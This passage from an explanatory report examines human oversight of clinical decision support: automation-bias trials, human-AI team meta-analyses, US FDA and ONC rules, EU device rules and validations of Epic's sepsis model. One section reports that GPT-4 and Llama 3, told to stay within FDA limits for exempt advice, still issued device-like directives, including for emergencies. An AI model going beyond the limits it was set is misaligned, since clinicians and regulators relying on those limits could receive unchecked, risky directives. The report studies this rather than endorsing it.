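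People also miss errors in advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. That is a fair reason not to treat AI advice as uniquely persuasive. But one flawed system can give the same bad advice to every doctor in a hospital, which a mistaken colleague usually can't.

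Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

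The physicians got both cues together, so the trial doesn't show which one worked. The result is encouraging for keeping a person in charge of the decision, but it counts against the view that doing so makes measurement unnecessary, because the physicians did better when they had estimates of how accurate the advice was. Someone would also need to test the traffic light, since a green light on wrong advice could make matters worse.

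### When people ignore good advice

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a lot of it among 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated how likely the skin lesion in each of 24 images was to be malignant, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise the rating. The researchers made the AI wrong on five of the images and told participants that it was about 80% accurate overall.

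| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one point, from 64% to 65%. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 79%. (Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong even if they leaned the right way, which makes the dermatologists look somewhat worse than they were.)

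The dermatologists kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept 90% of their wrong answers when it rightly contradicted them. They seem to have resisted advice in general, with little ability to single out the bad advice, although they did move slightly further towards the AI on the scale itself when it was right. The advice helped overall mainly because it had more than twice as many chances to correct a mistake as to cause one.

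Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models are much stronger, but that doesn't help a physician who dismisses their suggestions or asks the wrong question. The trial didn't establish which of these happened.

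Clinicians also override most automated warnings about prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports override rates between 49% and 96% for warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. These overrides may often be sensible. At one academic medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

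An alert's effect depends partly on how easy it is to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1% (517 of 52,146). The levels also covered different kinds of problem, with lower-risk ones at the bottom, so ease of dismissal doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the reminders come close to the second half of the dilemma, where errors in advice are safe because almost nobody acts on it.

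### Are people with AI better than either alone?

When a person decides with a system's advice, team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice both reduce it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They compared different kinds of task using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

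People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The shortfall was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19), though this difference could have been due to chance.

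The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI alone was 73% accurate on both. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which is still below the AI's 73%.

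The suggested explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, people are least useful for checking the systems that most outperform them, which also have the strongest case for adoption.

The pattern is much the same in an update restricted to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract the results, and by October 2026 had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement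 is reassuring.

Both analyses support giving people advice over giving them none, at least where a person has to make the decision anyway. The best evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no worse. So an AI that sometimes misleads its users can still do a lot of good, as researchers showed here by comparing outcomes.

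### What makes errors hard to catch

Time is the most obvious constraint. The physicians in the first Qazi trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no patient waiting. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The recruiter with 400 résumés can't check the whole ranking, however skilled they are.

A person also needs grounds for disagreement that don't come from the system, as Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had from seeing the catheter. A radiologist can look at a spot the AI has marked, but checking a full diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped more with finding tumours and polyps than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea directly.

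Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Green acknowledges that asking people for a preliminary decision first can improve results. But the dermatologists in Küper's study recorded their own answers first and then kept many wrong ones.

It is less clear whether explanations help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in their 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That comparison doesn't show that explanations caused the gains, and people could do better on average while also trusting wrong answers more.

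Rejecting advice is often harder than accepting it. Allegheny County's child welfare screeners need a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override their risk tool. This requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also gives a busy screener a reason to accept a score they doubt. Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one.

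Rare errors are hard to stay alert for and hard to study. If a system is wrong in one case in 100 and a reviewer handles 20 cases a day, the reviewer will see about one error a week, among 99 cases where checking finds nothing. In an experiment with 40 cases, about two-thirds of participants would never see an error at that rate, so researchers use much higher rates. This could make people look worse than they are at work, because more of the advice they get is wrong, or better, because frequent errors ought to put them on guard. With clinical alerts, by contrast, the usual problem is that most are false, so clinicians get into the habit of overriding them and miss the occasional true one, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns.

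### Green's critique and the replies

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight fail to catch errors and also make flawed tools easier to adopt. When officials and the public worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the promise of a human decision-maker reassures them, and the agency goes ahead without fixing the algorithm. Austria's public employment service, for example, uses an algorithm to inform decisions about what help job seekers get. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics raised its limitations, it described the algorithm as a "second opinion" that a person reviews. An agency that describes a tool in both ways can take credit for the tool's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

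Green is also sceptical of guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful oversight. If officials trust a tool so little that they want staff to reject its advice often, Green argues, they should improve the tool or stop using it. Green proposes that agencies should have to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned form of oversight works. Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone.

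One reply is that the evidence against human oversight is more mixed than Green suggests. Vaccaro's first analysis, which appeared after Green's work, indicates that people who are better than a tool at the task improve on it. This weakens any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it doesn't support a policy that requires oversight regardless of whether the people involved are better than the tool.

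Others accept the criticism but think good design can answer it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, and considers how the system's design, the person and the working environment help or hinder it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight should reduce the risks people introduce by intervening, and that organisations need ways to evaluate whether it works. Both papers offer frameworks rather than trials, so they don't show that good oversight is common or affordable. But a signature would not meet the standard they set unless someone had tested whether the oversight behind it works.

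Green agrees that better design would probably help somewhat, but argues that a problem would remain even if people caught every error. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, so no measurement of accuracy could settle their objection. A reviewer who removed every false match would only make the system easier to defend.

The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is also causal, and Green supports it with examples. It is hard to know whether Detroit's police would have given up facial recognition if nobody had promised human review. *Loomis* is a stronger example, because the court made the judge's discretion a condition of using the scores.

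## When does US law exempt clinical decision support from medical device review?

In *Loomis*, the court allowed risk scores as long as the judge remained free to depart from them. Congress took a similar approach to clinical decision support (CDS) in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. CDS is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The Act excludes some CDS from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but only if professionals can check the advice for themselves.

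### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts clinical decision support software from medical device review if it meets all four of the section's criteria. The examples in the table come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets the law.

| Criterion | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
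|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | Uses a single blood glucose result from the lab | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses the scan itself |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Lists treatment options for an irregular heart rhythm | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
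| 4. The developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies |

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by the data it uses. Vital signs that a nurse takes at separate visits are medical information, but hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements. The type of data is only a rough guide to risk. A doctor can read a radiologist's report but not a raw genetic sequence, which is a reason to be stricter about software that interprets the sequence. But software can draw a dangerously wrong conclusion from an accurate report.

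If software meets all four criteria, its developer can sell it without FDA clearance or approval. The developer also avoids the duties device makers have after a sale, such as reporting serious injuries and malfunctions to the agency. They also don't have to show the FDA anything, including how often the software's advice is right. Devices that do need review don't always get a thorough one, since many reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older product.

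The statute lets the FDA bring exempt software back under device law if the agency finds that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA needs evidence for such a finding, but device law doesn't require anyone to collect it for exempt software.

### A test of what the developer intends

Under criterion 4, the developer must intend the software to enable professionals to review the basis for its recommendations, "so that it is not the intent" that they rely primarily on those recommendations. This wording concerns the developer's purpose, not whether professionals actually rely on the recommendations. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how heavily lenders relied on the credit score.

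If a hospital discovered that its doctors accept 99% of a program's recommendations and almost never open the screen that explains them, that alone wouldn't make the program a device, because its developer may have sincerely intended the doctors to read the explanation. A test based on intent has a practical justification. A developer can't control what a busy doctor reads, and if legal status depended on actual reliance, the same program could be a device in one hospital and exempt in another. But the test also lets a developer satisfy criterion 4 without ever finding out what users do.

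The FDA comes closest to asking how doctors behave when it notes that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing. Such a test could show that doctors can find and understand the software's explanation, but it wouldn't necessarily show that they catch wrong advice.

Most of the FDA's recommendations under criterion 4 concern disclosure. Developers should name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The description should include the results of the clinical studies that validated the algorithm, and it should cover the data so that clinicians can judge whether it represents their patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data in its output.

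This information is useful, but the FDA sets no minimum for the results. A developer could meet criterion 4 by reporting a poor positive predictive value, while the developer of a much better program could fail it by not disclosing its studies. The FDA also doesn't seem to expect validation studies in every case. One of its examples of exempt software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. For that software, the FDA asks for a summary of how the algorithm works and "any validation studies, as appropriate".

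In another of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. The FDA would treat the software as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, doesn't show that the development and validation data were independent, and doesn't tell the clinician which variables drove the recommendation. The agency has no complaint about the software's accuracy, so the same algorithm could presumably qualify for the exemption if the developer supplied the missing information.

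The protection an independent review gives depends on the kind of software. If a program matches a patient to a clinical guideline, a doctor can check the recommendation by opening the guideline and seeing whether the patient fits it. If a statistical model estimates the patient's risk at 12%, the doctor can confirm that the weight and blood pressure are right and read a summary of the method, but can't tell from this one patient whether the figure should have been 20%. Only a comparison of predictions with outcomes across many patients would show that.

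### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its current guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction to its references to time-critical decisions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), a commentary by two lawyers, reports that the FDA did not ask for public comment first and calls this unusual for changes of this size. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

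The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA said such software failed criterion 3 because it gave the professional one specific output instead of a list of options. The agency said the same of any software that produced a risk score for a specific disease. It has now deleted both statements, though it still holds that software fails criterion 3 if it gives a specific output or directive. But if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the requirements for devices.

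Software in this category is still legally a device, but the result for the developer is much the same as an exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the FDA didn't read criterion 3 more broadly instead. They note that one advantage for the agency is that it can withdraw its discretion later.

The condition about a single appropriate recommendation is also hard to apply to risk scores, several of which are among the FDA's examples. A 12% risk of heart disease isn't a treatment option, so it's unclear what would make it the only appropriate one. Even when only one recommendation is appropriate, someone still needs to know how often the software gives it. The FDA leaves the developer to find that out and to make the first judgment about whether the condition applies.

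The FDA explains its new policy mainly through pairs of examples, in which a small change to the software means the agency will regulate it. In one pair, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for it. If the same software predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency doesn't give a cutoff between the two, so a developer whose software predicts risk over 30 days has to guess whether the FDA will regulate it.

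The time limit makes sense if the aim is to give a doctor time to think, order another test or ask a colleague. It works less well as a guide to which software needs measuring, because the FDA is leaving alone the long-range predictions, whose errors take longest to discover. A hospital can find out in a day whether a 24-hour prediction came true. But if a program underestimates ten-year risk by half, no one could detect the problem from a single patient's record, and doctors could withhold preventive treatment for years before anyone notices.

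The other pair is about antibiotics. The FDA won't enforce device requirements for software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose a bacterial infection, the FDA will regulate it as a device. Spectroscopy data is a signal, so the software fails criterion 1, and most clinicians would struggle to check the analysis. But the wrong antibiotic is just as harmful either way, and the additional data might well make the recommendation more accurate. A developer who wants to avoid review therefore has some reason to leave the data out.

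The FDA also relaxed its disclosure recommendations. It now asks for a summary "at a level of detail appropriate for the intended user" and suggests that developers put the most decision-relevant information first, to avoid overloading clinicians. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, and consider some of the 2022 recommendations virtually impossible to meet. Clinicians may also be more likely to read shorter explanations. But overall, Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the agency has put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that hasn't been properly validated can endanger patients.

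### Automation bias and sepsis alarms

The FDA recognizes that professionals don't always catch bad advice. Its guidance discusses automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because the software gave no prompt). The agency argues that the bias gets worse in emergencies, when users have too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet criterion 4, whatever its developer discloses. It also considers the level of automation.

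This is a sensible use of the evidence, but only part of it is about urgency. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial weren't making urgent decisions, and those given flawed advice still did worse than those given correct advice. For decisions that aren't urgent, the FDA relies mostly on disclosure. The second trial, which tested accuracy cues, gives that approach some support, but a rating shown with each recommendation is harder to overlook than a validation study in the product's labelling.

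The FDA classes sepsis alarms as medical devices. Its list of device software includes programs that analyse a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and then alert a professional. In the agency's view, these programs fail criterion 3 because they give a specific diagnostic output, and both criteria 3 and 4 because they support time-critical decisions. Hart's freedom to refuse the fluids in Nevada would therefore not have been enough to exempt such an alert. But an alert can count as a device without the FDA having reviewed it. If the developer believes its product is exempt and doesn't apply for review, the agency has to notice the product and act.

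### The transparency rule for health records software

Another federal rule has required developers to disclose information about predictive software whether or not it counts as a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but HHS (2023) reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

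ONC's HTI-1 rule has applied to predictive tools in certified software since the start of 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, describes the 31 "source attributes" that developers must make available to users. They include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. HTI-1 doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, but a hospital can compare the developer's figures with its own results.

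In December 2025 ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, to cut back the certification program. According to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria, revise seven, and "fully remove" the requirements for source attributes, which ONC called AI model cards.

ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" consulting one. It also said no research had shown that the cards improve how hospitals evaluate AI. It added that developers outside the program didn't face the same requirement, and that removing it would encourage innovation.

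The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change in a letter to the two agencies. In 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in decision-making software. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they knew little about how the vendor built them. Some had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether this affected bias. The letter also cites a Coalition for Health AI survey of its members, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important.

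This shows that hospitals want the information, but it doesn't quite answer ONC's claim that nobody uses the cards. The survey also drew on an organisation whose members are already interested in AI. But ONC also had little evidence. The requirement had applied for only about a year when the office proposed to remove it, which left very little time to study its effects and publish the results. The letter's suggestion to improve cards that people find hard to use is sensible.

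ONC was also thinking mainly of the clinician at the bedside. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on this point opposed the removal, and that some commenters saw the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety as the cards' real readers. Those staff decide whether the hospital uses a tool at all. If a card revealed that a developer had tested its tool only on younger patients, a hospital for elderly people could reject the tool before any doctor saw its recommendations.

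ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, gives December 28, 2026 as the main effective date. ONC removed only 14 criteria in the end, but it still removed the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule also removes the risk management requirements, including certification audits of how developers monitor model drift (a change in performance as patients or medical practice change). The $1.55 billion saving is the government's estimate for the whole rule.

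Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But the FDA doesn't review software that meets the four criteria. The discrimination rule requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. Those efforts can matter a great deal to patients, but they aren't a general check on accuracy. California adds in its letter that providers will find it harder to identify such tools without the cards.

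Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for decision support that falls outside device review. This is slightly overstated, because developers who want the exemption still have a reason to disclose their validation results under criterion 4. But the FDA doesn't have to check the disclosure before the software goes on sale, and criterion 4 doesn't require developers to track accuracy afterwards. A hospital can write both duties into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital may have trouble getting a large vendor to agree.

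### The European approach

The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats support for a medical decision as a reason for review. Under its Rule 11, software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is at least a class IIa device. The class rises if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, the developer needs an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body before it can sell the software. The regulation doesn't cover software that only stores or retrieves records. But it has no equivalent of criterion 4, so a developer can't avoid the assessment by showing doctors the basis for the advice. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 as part of a plan to simplify the device rules.

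US and EU law have treated warnings about drug interactions differently. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can be exempt from medical device review. In *Snitem* (case C-329/16), decided in 2017 under an earlier device law, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses.

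## What did testing show about clinical decision support already in use?

US law exempts some clinical decision support from device review, but hospitals and researchers can still test the software once it is in use. The best-known case is a sepsis warning from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every few minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert. Clinicians decide how to respond. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That year, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published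 what they described as its first independent validation. Until then, hospitals had to rely on results from Epic and from its studies with some customers, which put the AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong and Singh's team looked back at about 38,500 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it set off alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations, yet its sensitivity was only 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%. The invented sepsis alert in the first section has almost the same specificity (80%, compared with 83% here) but more than twice the sensitivity.

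Clinicians using Epic's sepsis prediction model would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they re-evaluated patients at every high score to catch sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

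In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between Epic's claimed accuracy and the Michigan team's findings to different definitions, not to an error in Epic's analysis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores from after a clinician had already acted, when even an accurate warning is too late to be useful as advice.

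Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that hospitals should do first. Epic said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But Michigan Medicine had adopted that threshold, and the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases with it and would have missed even more with a higher one. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

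Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients didn't get antibiotics in time, so a warning could have mattered a great deal. But they were among roughly 7,000 flagged hospitalizations, about one in 38, and the study couldn't show whether a busy clinician would have picked them out. Epic also cited a smaller study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

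Later tests of the same version were mostly discouraging. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens and colleagues examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults at Michigan. When they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. They suspect that the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions, because its data included tests and treatments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which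 the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several conditions.

Harris Health in Houston turned on the model in December 2022, well after the first Michigan results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) analysed 145,885 visits that began in Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. The model flagged only 15% of the patients who developed sepsis within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alerts were live, so they may have led doctors to order some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

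### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site and threshold. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so it doesn't seem to depend on clinicians' suspicions as heavily as the first version did.

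The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The four health systems couldn't test both versions silently, with the scores hidden from clinicians, because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran a silent trial on live patients before deciding whether to use version 2. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2's AUC there was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis, so a developer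 could honestly quote any of the three figures.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the method of counting made an even larger difference. They used silent scores from 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. The usual method takes one score per patient, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but clinicians can't pick scores this way because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When the researchers instead checked throughout the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

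The table uses one result per patient or visit. Only the two rows from Wong and colleagues compare the versions on the same patients.

| Test | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, whole stay | 1 | Not given | 41% | 31% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
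| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, definition used in training | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not trained locally | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

So the second version is an improvement, but between 74% and 89% of the patients it flags in these tests don't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest muting further alerts for a while after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms muted later correct alerts. Their results may be worse than usual because Tufts hadn't trained the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues, whose sites had trained it on theirs, got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours.

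In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. None of these tests of version 2 measured whether it saves lives.

### How many hospitals test their tools?

The surveys seem to disagree about how often hospitals do this kind of testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in a federal brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, that 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated it for accuracy. But in a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, the figures for 2023 were 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to McDill (2025) in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*.

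Nong's figures are lower mostly because the two studies differ in which answers they count as a yes. Both measure local validation, since they use the same American Hospital Association survey, which asks what share of a hospital's models have been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system".

| Hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of their models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
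| All or most of their models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any of their models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most of their models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong's figures almost match the "all or most" rows for 2023. MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 hospitals in Nong's study used such models, the same number as in the federal brief. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports 62.6% and 45% for "all or most" models in the same year. The remaining gap of a percentage point or two may come from weighting or from how the researchers treated missing answers.

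The best figure for 2024 is therefore 71%, and even that is probably too high. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and those that test their tools may have been more likely to do so. Another 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had evaluated any model for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. Evaluation was also much more common in multi-hospital systems, where 76% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, which often have fewer staff who could do it.

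The survey doesn't cover what the evaluations found or what the hospital did next. A hospital that found its sepsis alerts nearly useless and left them on would still count as having evaluated them. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggests several reasons why hospitals skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical capacity and "a perception that it’s not required". That perception is largely correct for much of the software outside device review.

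### Language models and the limits of an instruction

A conventional risk model always produces the same kind of output, so its developer can say whether that output is a score, a list of options or a directive. A general-purpose language model can produce all three. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) instructed GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support. Both models still gave device-like recommendations, including specific instructions for emergencies.

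Both models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The FDA has also relaxed its position on single recommendations since the study, though not for time-critical decisions. The researchers tested what kind of advice the models gave, not how often it was right. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will give only exempt advice when told to, so even the claim that a product is advisory in the FDA's sense needs testing.

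### Penda Health's two studies

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most patients. Penda and its records vendor developed AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the clinician writes it. A green mark means the tool has found no problem, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may then disregard. Kenya's device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. Penda tested it anyway, first in a study with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and then in a randomised trial with outside researchers.

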